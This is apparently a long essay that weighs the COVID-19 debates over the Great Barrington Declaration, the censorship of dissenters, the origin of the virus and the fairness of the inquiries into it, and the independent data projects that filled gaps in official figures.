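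Supporters of the declaration reply that lockdowns also protected care homes poorly, and the death toll in England's first wave supports this. That is a good reason to protect the homes better, but not to let the virus spread outside them.

### What Sweden shows

Both sides cite Sweden, which never locked down but did not follow the declaration either. In the spring of 2020 the government banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes, moved teaching for older pupils and university students online, and asked people to work from home. Most Swedes, including those at low risk, changed their habits.

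By the end of 2020 Sweden had recorded about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as Norway or Finland, and about four times as many as Denmark. Nearly half of the Swedes who died had lived in care homes. In December the Corona Commission, the official Swedish inquiry, concluded that the attempt to protect older people had failed. It criticised the organisation of elderly care, but held that the main cause of the deaths in care homes was the general spread of the virus. Sweden's experience is probably the best evidence against focused protection, because Sweden is a rich country that had made protecting older people an explicit aim.

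Sweden looks much better over a longer period. Many estimates put its excess deaths for 2020–2022 among the lowest in Europe, close to those of its neighbours, whose deaths rose later. In its final 2022 report, the commission said that Sweden had been right to rely mainly on voluntary measures, but should have taken stronger ones in February and March 2020. Many Swedes also live alone, and the country has high trust in government and high vaccine uptake, so other countries might not have done as well with the same policy. Sweden's record is a reasonable argument against long lockdowns, but it gives little support for returning to normal life before a vaccine.

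In October 2020, nobody could know when a vaccine would arrive. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-signed the Great Barrington Declaration, believed that one would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. Pfizer announced its trial result 36 days after the signing. The signatories can't be blamed for not knowing the result, but what people knew then still favoured waiting, because several vaccines were already in final trials and a government can lift restrictions later but cannot reverse an infection.

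### Access to power

The dissenters reached political leaders more easily than most scientists did. *More Effective, More Efficient, More Equitable*, a report by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes two meetings that Scott Atlas, a radiologist who advised President Trump, apparently arranged for supporters of herd immunity. One was with Trump in August 2020 and the other was with the health secretary, Alex Azar, in October. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, refused to attend the August meeting and called the guests "a fringe group". In Britain, Gupta spoke to Boris Johnson on 20 September, the day before SAGE proposed a short lockdown.

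Francis Collins led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. On 8 October he emailed Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, and two other colleagues about "the three fringe epidemiologists" who had met Azar. He wanted "a quick and devastating published takedown" of the declaration's premises.

In a January 2024 interview, Collins said he had feared that a plan without scientific debate behind it could quickly become national policy and kill tens of thousands of people (House Oversight Committee, 2024). He denied telling anyone at NIH or Fauci's institute to write a reply. He also said that by "fringe" he had meant the proposal and not its authors, although the email applied the word to the authors. Grabien's *Francis Collins Says the Great Barrington Declaration Tried to ‘Short Circuit’* reports that he later regretted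 some of his wording but still thought the proposal dangerous.

His alarm was reasonable, and publishing a rebuttal is an ordinary part of science. The objection is that he was the one asking for it, when many of the researchers who might have defended the declaration depended on his agency's grants and could easily guess what he thought of people who defended it. There is no evidence that he threatened anyone's funding, but he did not remember seeking a meeting with Azar to present the other side.

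An open debate might also have improved the case for official policy. Collins told the committee that 30 or 40% of the people who had died were under 65, but the true share in the United States in 2020 was about 20%.

Collins was franker about the harm done by restrictions in July 2023, at a meeting of Braver Angels, a group that brings Republicans and Democrats together. Deseret News' *Eye-opening admission of Francis Collins* (2024), by a Braver Angels board member who attended, says Collins admitted that officials had not considered the effects on jobs, small businesses and children's education. A column in the Jewish World Review quotes him as saying that public health officials "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and none to avoiding disruption. The declaration had made much the same complaint three years earlier.

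### Moderation and the courts

Social media companies went further than Collins. In April 2021 YouTube removed a video of a discussion between Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, Atlas and the declaration's three authors. Fox Business' *YouTube pulls Florida Gov. DeSantis coronavirus roundtable video* suggests that YouTube likely removed it because Kulldorff said children should not wear masks at school and Bhattacharya called masks "developmentally inappropriate" for them.

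YouTube treated the remarks as medical misinformation, but health authorities disagreed about the age at which children should wear masks. The CDC recommended masks from the age of two and the WHO only from the age of 12 (WJCT News, 2021). The video remained available on a Florida public affairs site, according to KFF Health News' *Censorship or Misinformation*. Documents released by Twitter's new owner in 2022 showed that the company had also kept Bhattacharya's posts out of its list of trending topics.

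Critics doubt that any of this amounted to silencing. Science-Based Medicine's *The GBD is silencing me* mocks the idea, and the scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration (GBD) often appeared in newspapers and on television. Still, people can be famous and lose access to the places where most of the public would have heard their argument.

Missouri and Louisiana, joined by Bhattacharya, Kulldorff and others, sued the federal government in 2022, claiming that officials had pressured social media platforms into removing lawful posts. A district court and an appeal court largely agreed, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the order the plaintiffs had won. According to the syllabus of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had to show that a particular official's pressure had probably led a particular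 platform to restrict one of them, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had started restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the contacts with officials that the plaintiffs complained about. The majority accepted that officials had influenced some decisions, but did not rule on whether the pressure was lawful.

In his *Murthy Dissent* (2024), U.S. Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito conceded that some posts about COVID-19 were untrue or misleading, and that some may have been dangerous, but said that valuable speech was also suppressed.

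The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement under President Trump. Judge Terry Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10-year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. For ten years, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the surgeon general, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening to punish five platforms over the plaintiffs' lawful posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong. The decree covers only three individuals and officials of the two states. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that it seems to follow a rule against such threats that the Supreme Court had already set in 2024.

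Senator Eric Schmitt's office (2026) announced that the settlement "concludes" that the government had censored Americans, but the decree states that it should not be read as an admission. The settlement is weak evidence of whether censorship occurred, because by 2026 the defendants agreed with the plaintiffs. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), the attorney general accused the previous administration of coercion. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff had left the case by then because they had taken jobs in a department they were suing.

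### Threats against official advisers

Some official experts faced physical harassment and death threats. Two men grabbed Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park in June 2021. His deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. The inquiry condemned the abuse of advisers. In 2022, an American court sentenced a man to three years in prison for threatening to kill Fauci, Collins and others. In Belgium, the virologist Marc Van Ranst spent weeks in a safe house in 2021 while police searched for an armed soldier who had threatened him.

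*Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% had received death threats. Scientists with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. Bhattacharya has said he received death threats too. The danger continued after the emergency ended. In August 2025, a man who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his ill health fired hundreds of rounds at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer.

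Threats also distort debate. Scientists on either side who expect them have a reason to stay silent, and officials under guard may find it harder to tell honest critics from dangerous ones.

### Did it cost science its credibility?

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023. Among Republicans, the share fell from 85% to 61%. The timing suggests that the treatment of dissenters was not the main cause, since the overall share had already fallen to 77% by December 2021, when Collins's email first became public.

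Overconfident official statements probably damaged public trust more than the email did. In July 2021 President Biden said that vaccinated people would not go to hospital or die, although a small number already had. Party loyalty and anger about closed schools probably also contributed to distrust. But the email gave people who already distrusted officials a document to point to, which may have made their distrust harder to reverse.

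*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that intolerance of dissent made policy worse, because officials rarely had to defend their choices against a serious opponent. The book shows that pandemic plans written before 2020 often rated the evidence for measures such as closures and quarantine as weak, and warned about their costs. Governments adopted the measures anyway, and many scientists and journalists then treated questioning them as immoral. Macedo and Lee also find that American states with stricter rules did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived. Afterwards, Republican states, where fewer people were vaccinated, had higher death rates.

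Critics of the book object more to its comparison of states than to its account of the debate. The virus hit New York and its neighbours before any state had rules, which makes strict states look bad. People in states with loose rules also stayed at home when infections rose, so the rules are a poor measure of what people did. The older planning documents mostly concerned influenza, and weak evidence that a measure works is not evidence that it doesn't.

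These objections are largely right, and the state comparison cannot show that restrictions were useless. But the argument about debate still holds, because Collins's own admission supports it, as does his allies' reluctance to argue in public. In 2024 Braver Angels looked for someone to discuss public health authority with Bhattacharya. The epidemiologist who accepted says in Your Local Epidemiologist's *The test of open dialogue* that five people had declined before she was asked.

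### A dissenter in charge

The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya as director of NIH in March 2025, by 53 to 47. In February 2026 he also became acting head of the CDC. He had promised to encourage dissent, and his staff soon tested that promise.

In June 2025 more than 300 NIH employees, most of them anonymous, endorsed the "Bethesda Declaration", which accused the agency of cancelling research for political reasons. Its title and form copied the Great Barrington Declaration, which NIH director Jay Bhattacharya had co-written. Bhattacharya said the employees misunderstood some of his policies, but he called respectful dissent productive and met some of the organisers. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended about 140 employees who had signed a similar letter.

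Other cases reflect less well on Bhattacharya. Kevin Hall, a leading NIH nutrition researcher, took early retirement in April 2025, saying that officials had censored his answers to a reporter about ultra-processed food. The health department denied it. In November NIH put Jenna Norton, an organiser of the Bethesda Declaration, on leave without a public explanation. The agency also cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects the administration disliked, such as diversity and gender. Bhattacharya defended many of the cuts as removing ideology from science, but losing a grant limits a researcher's freedom to dissent more than receiving a rude email does.

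In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of the CDC's outside vaccine advisers and appointed replacements, with Kulldorff as chairman. Leaders who had once complained of being excluded mostly changed who was excluded, and do not seem to have built a fairer way of handling disagreement.

### Telling useful dissent from error

An expert's reputation was a poor guide to whether their claims were right. The Great Barrington Declaration, written by scientists with distinguished careers, opposed the official consensus. The aerosol scientists, who also had distinguished careers, opposed it too. Health authorities needed a way to examine the claims on their merits, quickly enough to affect policy.

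A workable way to assess a dissenting proposal would start by judging each part separately. Testing care-home staff more often was cheap and easy to reverse, so governments could have tried it on modest evidence. Reopening schools was riskier, but many European countries were already doing it. Letting the virus spread among younger people was irreversible and needed much better evidence. Collins and the John Snow Memorandum attacked the package as a whole, which made it easy to overlook its better parts.

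Each side in such a dispute should have to give numbers. The Great Barrington Declaration could have said how many people over 65 were expected to catch the virus, and what result would be grounds for abandoning its plan. Officials could have said how many deaths they expected each restriction to prevent, what harm and expense it would cause, and when they would review it. Written forecasts would also give both sides a track record. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate who co-signed the declaration, had predicted in July 2020 that the American epidemic would be over in four weeks with fewer than 170,000 deaths. By October there had been more than 200,000. That was a reason to give his next forecast less weight, just as the WHO's insistence that the virus was not airborne was a reason to doubt its next statement on transmission.

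Choosing the judge is harder. An agency should not rule on criticism of its own policy, and a politician may pick the expert he likes, as Trump did with Atlas. Before an emergency, a national academy of sciences could appoint a standing panel with members from several disciplines, which would publish both the arguments and its verdict within a week. The panel could assess whether care homes can be protected during a large outbreak, but elected governments would still have to decide how many months of school a child should lose to prevent one death. They would also have to keep existing measures in place during the review, because infections can multiply in a week.

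## Could scientific institutions investigate the origin of the virus fairly?

The origin of the virus was the question for which impartial judges were hardest to find. Many of the scientists who knew most about bat coronaviruses had collected them, experimented on them or funded the experiments, and the government with the best evidence had reasons to keep it secret. Whether the inquiry was fair doesn't settle which explanation is true, because a biased investigator can still reach the right answer.

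One of the two main hypotheses is that the virus spread to people from animals in the wildlife trade, probably at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan or on the way there. The other is a research-related accident, in which someone caught a natural or modified virus while collecting samples from bats or working in a laboratory.

### The case for the market

The strongest evidence for a market origin is where the first known patients lived. Worobey, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter*, mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019. Of these, 120 had no known link to the market, yet half of those 120 lived within 4 km of it, compared with a median distance of 16 km for the city's population.

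Doctors may have found these patients because they were looking near the market. An early official case definition counted a link to the market as evidence of the disease, and mild cases went unnoticed. Worobey and colleagues reply that hospitals diagnosed the first patients before anyone suspected the market, and that the cases not linked to the market were still unusually centred on it after the 36 nearest were excluded. In 2024 the statisticians Dietrich Stoyan and Sung Nok Chiu objected that an epidemic need not have begun at the centre of a cluster of patients' homes. They are right, because an infected visitor could have brought the virus to the market.

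Blood tests only loosely limit how far the virus could have spread before December 2019. Chinese scientists found no antibodies in samples taken from 32,484 Wuhan donors before that month. The chance that the samples missed every infected person was 5% if 1,000 of the city's 11 million people had already caught the virus, and 55% if 200 had.

Samples from the market also point towards wildlife as the source. *What we can and cannot learn from SARS-CoV-2 and animals* reports that 33 of the first 585 samples contained the virus, and 31 of those came from the western side, where traders sold wild animals. In *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter*, Crits-Christoph and colleagues found the virus and genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it, in the same stalls.

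But people had been catching the virus at the market for weeks by then, and could have left it on those surfaces. The virologist Jesse Bloom found in 2023 that the amount of virus in a sample correlated more strongly with genetic material from fish, which cannot catch it, than with that from raccoon dogs. Officials tested 457 animals in and around the market, and all were negative, but the published list includes no raccoon dogs or civets.

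A third argument comes from the virus's family tree. Early viruses belong to two lineages, A and B, which differ at only two of about 30,000 positions in the genome. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues estimated in 2022 that B entered humans around 18 November 2019 and that A entered separately, days or weeks later. Two separate infections would fit a supply of infected animals much better than a single laboratory accident.

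The argument for two introductions is weaker than it first seemed. After Pekar's team corrected errors in its code, the statistical support for two introductions fell from about 60:1 to about 4:1. *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree* shows that comparison with bat viruses and the dates of the samples give conflicting evidence about which virus came first. If lineage B evolved from lineage A in people, one introduction would be enough to explain both.

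Some scientists argued that an even older lineage had spread in Wuhan, citing patients in Guangdong who had travelled to Wuhan. *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data* argues that these patients belonged to a single cluster and had visited a relative who was in a Wuhan hospital with pneumonia, so they are weak evidence of what was spreading in the rest of the city.

### The case for a research accident

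The Wuhan Institute of Virology had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. In *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important*, Bannan (2026) points out that its researchers had once used Wuhan residents as a comparison group because they were unlikely to come into contact with infected bats. Jason Bannan worked on the pandemic's origin as an FBI scientist, though he writes that the views are his own.

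The Wuhan Institute of Virology did gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Some of its altered viruses infected human cells more readily and caused worse illness in mice that had a human receptor. It did much of its coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. Ralph Baric, an American collaborator, told Congress he had warned that this was inadequate. Laboratory accidents infected workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing with SARS in 2003 and 2004.

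The most suggestive document is a grant proposal, DEFUSE. In 2018 the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, joined the Wuhan institute and others in asking the US military's research agency to fund work on bat coronaviruses. They proposed inserting furin cleavage sites into SARS-like viruses. A human enzyme cuts the spike protein at these sites, which helps the virus enter cells. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, and no other known virus in its immediate family does. The agency rejected the proposal. Bannan reports that Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, told Congress in 2024 that he had never asked the institute whether it went ahead with the work anyway.

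DEFUSE shows that researchers had proposed inserting cleavage sites, but not that anyone did so, and it assigned that work to Baric's laboratory in North Carolina. More distantly related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, have acquired such sites naturally. There is also no evidence that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had a virus similar enough to turn into SARS-CoV-2. Its closest published virus, RaTG13, matches 96.1% of the genome, which leaves nearly 1,200 differences. American intelligence analysts expected a direct ancestor to match more than 99%, or have fewer than 300 differences.

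The early cases do not suggest a laboratory origin either. None of the first 174 known patients was a scientist working on bat coronaviruses, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses*, although the list of early cases is almost certainly incomplete.

Bannan also argues that the virus changed little in its first months, as if it had already adapted to humans. But a 2025 study by Havens and colleagues found no sign that Ebola, influenza or SARS viruses had adapted just before they jumped to people, so a virus that spreads well from the start is not especially suspicious. Bannan's other argument is that nobody has found an infected animal, whereas investigators found infected civets within months of identifying SARS.

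A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations replied that Ebola emerged in 1976 and its host is still unknown. The comparison with SARS is also fair only if the search was equally good. After SARS, officials tested animals at the markets and traced some to their farms. In 2020, the animals most suspected of carrying the virus were gone from the Huanan market before anyone tested them, and a later survey of wildlife across China included only 95 raccoon dogs.

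Both a natural origin and a laboratory leak involve a coincidence. If an animal virus could break out in any Chinese city, in proportion to population, the chance of an outbreak in Wuhan, the city with the leading SARS laboratory, is about 1.3%, since Wuhan has 11 million of China's roughly 850 million city dwellers. If the virus leaked, and the first visible cluster could appear at any busy place in Wuhan, in proportion to its visitors, the chance of it appearing at one of the city's four wildlife markets is about 0.08%, which was their share of visits to such places by Worobey and colleagues' count of social media check-ins. These figures favour a market origin over a leak by about 16 to 1.

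That ratio may overstate the case for an animal origin, because crowded food markets may spread the virus unusually well, as one in Beijing did in June 2020. If wildlife markets were 16 times as likely to host the first visible cluster as their visitor numbers suggest, the ratio would favor neither explanation. The calculation also leaves out how often each kind of event happens, which nobody knows well. An animal origin is still the more likely explanation, but the evidence falls well short of proof.

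### A letter and a paper

On 19 February 2020, when almost none of this evidence was available, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet*. They condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin and declared no competing interests. Daszak had drafted the letter, and his organisation, EcoHealth, had passed American government money to the Wuhan institute for coronavirus research. Emails released later showed that he had not wanted readers to link the letter to any one organisation.

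*The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from Daszak only in June 2021. By then he had served on the WHO's mission to Wuhan and led a task force on the virus's origin for *The Lancet*'s COVID-19 commission. The commission's chairman, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, disbanded the task force that September because of its members' links to EcoHealth. Sachs has since argued in *The Origins of COVID-19 and the Urgent Case for U.S.-Sino Cooperation* that both hypotheses are viable.

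Daszak's expertise was relevant, and he may have believed everything in the letter. But readers needed to know that a laboratory accident would have been a disaster for his organisation. His secrecy is weak evidence that an accident happened, because even an unfounded suspicion threatened his funding.

"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, had more influence among scientists. In it, the virologist Kristian Andersen and four other scientists wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". On 31 January, Andersen had emailed Anthony Fauci that some features of the virus might look engineered. The next day Jeremy Farrar, director of the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, held a conference call with Fauci, Andersen and others. According to NPR, Fauci wrote in his notes of the call, released in July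 2026, that "there was not total agreement".

Private messages released in 2023 show the authors' doubts. In early February, Andersen called a laboratory escape likely because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this kind of work. His co-author Andrew Rambaut worried about the uproar that would follow if serious scientists accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and were content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. In mid-April, a month after publication, Andersen wrote that he was still not fully convinced that no laboratory culture had been involved.

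The authors say that they changed their minds as evidence came in, which is how science should work. Pangolin viruses turned out to have a very similar receptor-binding region, so one of the features that had worried the authors clearly existed in nature, but these viruses did not explain the furin cleavage site. Four of the authors defended their research again in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic* (Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues, 2025), which cites the WHO advisers' finding that an animal origin has the best support.

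The evidence available in March 2020 supported the claim that a natural origin was more likely, but it did not justify dismissing every kind of accident. The escape of an unmodified virus, for example, would have left no trace in the genome. The messages suggest that at least one author was less confident in the published view than the paper implied.

The funders' role is also a problem. *Breaking Trust*, a review of how American health officials communicated, says Fauci gave uncredited editorial input. The best-documented edit came from Farrar, who proposed changing "unlikely" to "improbable" in a sentence about laboratory manipulation. Such input matters mainly because the paper did not acknowledge it. In April 2020 Fauci cited the paper at a White House briefing as the work of independent experts, without mentioning his part in the discussions that led to it.

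### What the WHO's investigators could see

In July 2020, the WHO and China agreed on terms for a joint study, and international experts reached Wuhan in January 2021. They and an equal number of Chinese colleagues had to agree on a report. Al Jazeera's *COVID-19 origin still ‘inconclusive’ after years-long WHO study* recounts that the joint team called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". The team rated infection through imported frozen food, a theory the Chinese government favoured, as more likely.

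The joint WHO-China team had little basis for ruling out a leak. Staff at the Wuhan Institute of Virology said they followed proper procedures, but the visiting scientists did not inspect the laboratories. China also refused to hand over the raw records of the 174 early cases. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention a leak only if the report recommended no further study of it. On the day the report came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the assessment of a laboratory accident had not been extensive enough.

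The WHO then appointed 27 experts to a new advisory group, SAGO. After 52 meetings, SAGO published its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), which concludes that the weight of available evidence suggests an animal origin but that an accident "can however not be ruled out". The group found no evidence for deliberate manipulation or for the frozen-food theory.

According to WHO's advisers, China had not supplied:

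- more than 500 virus sequences from patients in the first weeks of 2020;
- details of which animals the Wuhan markets sold and where they came from;
- staff health records, safety audits and research records from the Wuhan laboratories.

Chinese scientists held back important genetic data from the market until 2023. The United States refused to share the material behind its intelligence reports, and Germany said its report was unfinished. In April 2025 the Chinese government said that the search in China was complete and that similar investigations should take place in other countries.

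China's secrecy does not clearly favour either hypothesis. A government hiding a laboratory accident would withhold staff records, but China also withheld evidence about the illegal wildlife trade in markets, which would be embarrassing too.

It does, however, weaken SAGO's appeal to "the weight of available evidence". Outside scientists could study genomes and maps of early cases without China's permission, but only China could release the laboratories' records. SAGO also relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers, and an undisclosed accident is unlikely to lead to any. Its conclusion is reasonable, but the lack of published evidence for an accident should count for less than it would after a full inspection.

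Politics affected SAGO itself. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth scientist resigned two weeks before publication. The Cuban member signed but objected to evaluating a laboratory accident at all. Even so, SAGO was much more open than the 2021 team, because it published these disagreements and listed the information it had not received. In the *Nature* article *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the original members restated their conclusion. A critic quoted by IPS (2025) complained that SAGO's report added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found.

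### Intelligence agencies and the White House

American intelligence agencies had secret sources as well as scientific papers, but they did not agree either. Analysts attach a level of confidence to each judgement, and low confidence means the information is thin, fragmentary or open to several readings.

| Assessment | Infected animal | Laboratory-related accident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
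| 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies (low) | FBI (moderate) | Three agencies |
| 2023 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI (moderate), Department of Energy (low) | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | FBI, Department of Energy, CIA (low) | One agency |

All the agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all agreed that it had not been genetically engineered. In 2023 they reported no direct evidence that a Wuhan laboratory had held the virus or had a relevant accident before the pandemic.

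The dates suggest that political pressure was not the reason the CIA changed its view of the virus's origin. *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a memo recording the change that is dated 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The change had looked political because news reports that month said it came without new intelligence, just as Trump's appointee took over the agency. The article is by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that obtained the memo by suing the government.

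In March 2025, German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had estimated in 2020 that there was an 80–95% chance the virus came from a laboratory accident. The service had published no evidence that outsiders could check.

Another early assessment became public in June 2026. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave equal weight in May 2020 to natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus and the escape of a modified one. Taken literally, that makes an accident twice as likely as natural emergence, but only because the analysts split accidents into two possibilities and counted natural emergence as one. If they had also split natural emergence, into infection at a farm and infection at a market, and weighted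 all four possibilities equally, the odds would have been even.

By then the US government no longer treated the question as open. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents an accident as the true origin. It argues that the virus has a feature "not found in nature", which is wrong if the feature is the furin cleavage site. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a statement from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, accuses Fauci of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. U.S. Right to Know, which has spent years pursuing evidence of a leak, judged that the statement went further than the documents released with it. The documents show that officials consulted Fauci, but also that they decided in July 2021 not to ask him to review an assessment, because he had a conflict of interest.

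A CIA officer, James Erdman, told the Senate in 2026 that managers had repeatedly overridden analysts who thought a lab leak more likely. The agency called his testimony "dishonest political theater", and Erdman himself said he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. His claims deserve an independent check, but the current administration is poorly placed to provide one, because finding that the virus leaked would support its quarrel with China and its case against Fauci. Earlier officials had the opposite interest, because the National Institutes of Health had helped to fund the Wuhan institute's work.

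### What experts believe

The best survey of specialists comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which received usable answers from 168 experts, including 78 epidemiologists and 74 virologists. The average probability they gave a natural origin was 77%, and the median was 90%. The average was lower because a minority thought an accident quite likely. According to Medical Brief, the average for a research-related accident was 21%, and the survey left out experts in China and other countries rated "not free" to avoid putting them at risk.

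Biosafety Now's *Specialist Opinion* points out that only 15% of the 1,138 people approached gave usable answers. Virologists might also have a professional reason to doubt an accident, but answers did not differ clearly between fields, which suggests that self-interest does not explain the result. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports a similar figure from more than 50 forecasters with excellent records and less at stake, who discussed the question online and put the probability of a natural origin at 74%.

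These surveys make it hard to defend either the 2020 claim that no laboratory scenario was plausible or the White House's current certainty. They cannot replace the missing records, which the respondents had not seen either.

### How air-accident investigators stay independent

Air-crash investigators face similar conflicts of interest. The people who understand an aircraft best often work for the company that built it, and the government running the investigation may own the airline.

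Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can send representatives, who see the evidence and can have their disagreements attached to the final report. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent another accident, and any legal case must be separate. Investigators should publish a final report within a year if they can.

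When a plane crashes in the United States, the manufacturer and airline supply engineers and facts to the investigation, but the National Transportation Safety Board writes the conclusions. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely.

The same principle, applied to a new virus, would have let Daszak and Baric give evidence but not judge it. An equivalent body would need permanent staff and money before an outbreak, and its members could not have recent grants from the laboratories concerned or joint papers with them. It would also have to arrive within days. The Huanan market closed on 1 January 2020, and SAGO was not set up until almost two years later.

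Laboratories have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which preserves much of the evidence whatever anyone does after a crash. The Wuhan institute took its main virus database offline in September 2019, citing attempts to hack it, and outsiders still cannot check what it contained. Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses could regularly deposit sealed copies of their sequences, freezer inventories and accident logs abroad, for investigators to open only after an outbreak. Sealing the copies would protect researchers from rivals who might publish first.

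Getting governments to comply is the hardest part. Countries accept air-crash rules partly because crashes recur and each country wants access to the investigation when its own aircraft crash abroad. A government that may have started a pandemic has much more to lose and less reason to expect cooperation in return. Even the aviation rules cannot force governments to be open. Three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing 132 people, China had not published a final report.

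Funders have more leverage if they set conditions beforehand. The National Institutes of Health asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks in 2021 and never received them. It could have made each year's funding conditional on the institute regularly depositing those records.

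## What did independent data projects and outside analysts supply?

Academics, journalists and volunteers filled many gaps in what governments knew about the pandemic, though they could not see the Wuhan laboratories' records. Officials came to use some of their figures, but others had almost no effect even when they were right or nearly right.

### Counting cases and tests

On 22 January 2020 Lauren Gardner, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and her graduate student Ensheng Dong published an online map of known cases around the world. At first they entered the figures by hand. At its peak the dashboard received more than a billion requests a day, partly because the WHO published its own counts in daily documents that were slow to appear and hard to analyse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation led by a CDC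 scientist, scored American case forecasts against Johns Hopkins's counts.

Our World in Data, a small research group linked to Oxford University, compiled figures on tests and later on vaccinations. No international body was compiling comparable testing figures, so the group's staff collected them country by country and recorded whether each government counted tests or people tested.

The United States had no reliable national count of tests either. Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, journalists at *The Atlantic*, emailed health officials in every state to find out whether case numbers were low because few people were infected or because few had been tested. They found that few had been tested, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The COVID Tracking Project is nearly gone*. Madrigal and Meyer then worked with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who was keeping his own tally, and from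 7 March their COVID Tracking Project published figures for every state. The project grew to hundreds of volunteers and up to 30 paid contractors, according to the Online Archive of California's *COVID Tracking Project records*.

The CDC published some national data, but the COVID Tracking Project complained on 23 March that they were incomplete and several days behind the states' own reports. The federal government did not at first require states to report specific data, though Madrigal later said it could have (Audacy's *Why has The COVID Tracking Project stopped data collection?*).

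The volunteers also caught a serious error. In May 2020 they compared their state figures with the CDC's and found large mismatches, mostly because the federal government was combining tests for current infection with antibody tests for past infection. This overstates how much a country is testing for current infections. Erin Kissane, the managing editor, told the software company Tableau (2020) that the mistake might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time.

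The COVID Tracking Project says in *Our Analysis* that two presidential administrations, the CDC, the FDA and more than 1,000 academic papers used its data. Its founders had planned to work for a couple of weeks at most, according to Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates*. They stopped collecting data after exactly a year, by which time the federal figures had improved.

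### Finding the virus in Seattle

The Seattle Flu Study, funded by Bill Gates's private office, had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers since 2018 to learn how influenza spreads through a city. In February 2020, official rules still limited coronavirus tests mainly to people who had travelled to China or had contact with a known patient, so testing could hardly detect local spread. The study team, led by Helen Chu, tested its swabs anyway, and on 28 February it found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled.

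The biologist Trevor Bedford compared the teenager's virus with that of the first known American patient, a man who had returned to the same county from Wuhan in January. The new genome looked like a descendant of the old one, and Bedford concluded that the virus had been spreading undetected for about six weeks. Later research found it more likely that a separate, later arrival had started the outbreak, so his date was probably wrong. But he had correctly concluded that the virus was spreading locally, which was what officials most needed to know.

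Local authorities took the finding seriously, but in March state regulators told the team to stop testing because its research laboratory was not certified to report results to patients. Later that month the researchers started a home-testing programme with the county health department. The FDA paused the programme in May because it lacked emergency authorisation.

### Finding vaccine by telephone

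In mid-January 2021, California reported that it had given only 27% of the vaccine doses it had received. People were making dozens of calls to find a shot, and the state's health website offered no help desk or links to vaccination sites, according to Iowa Public Radio (2021).

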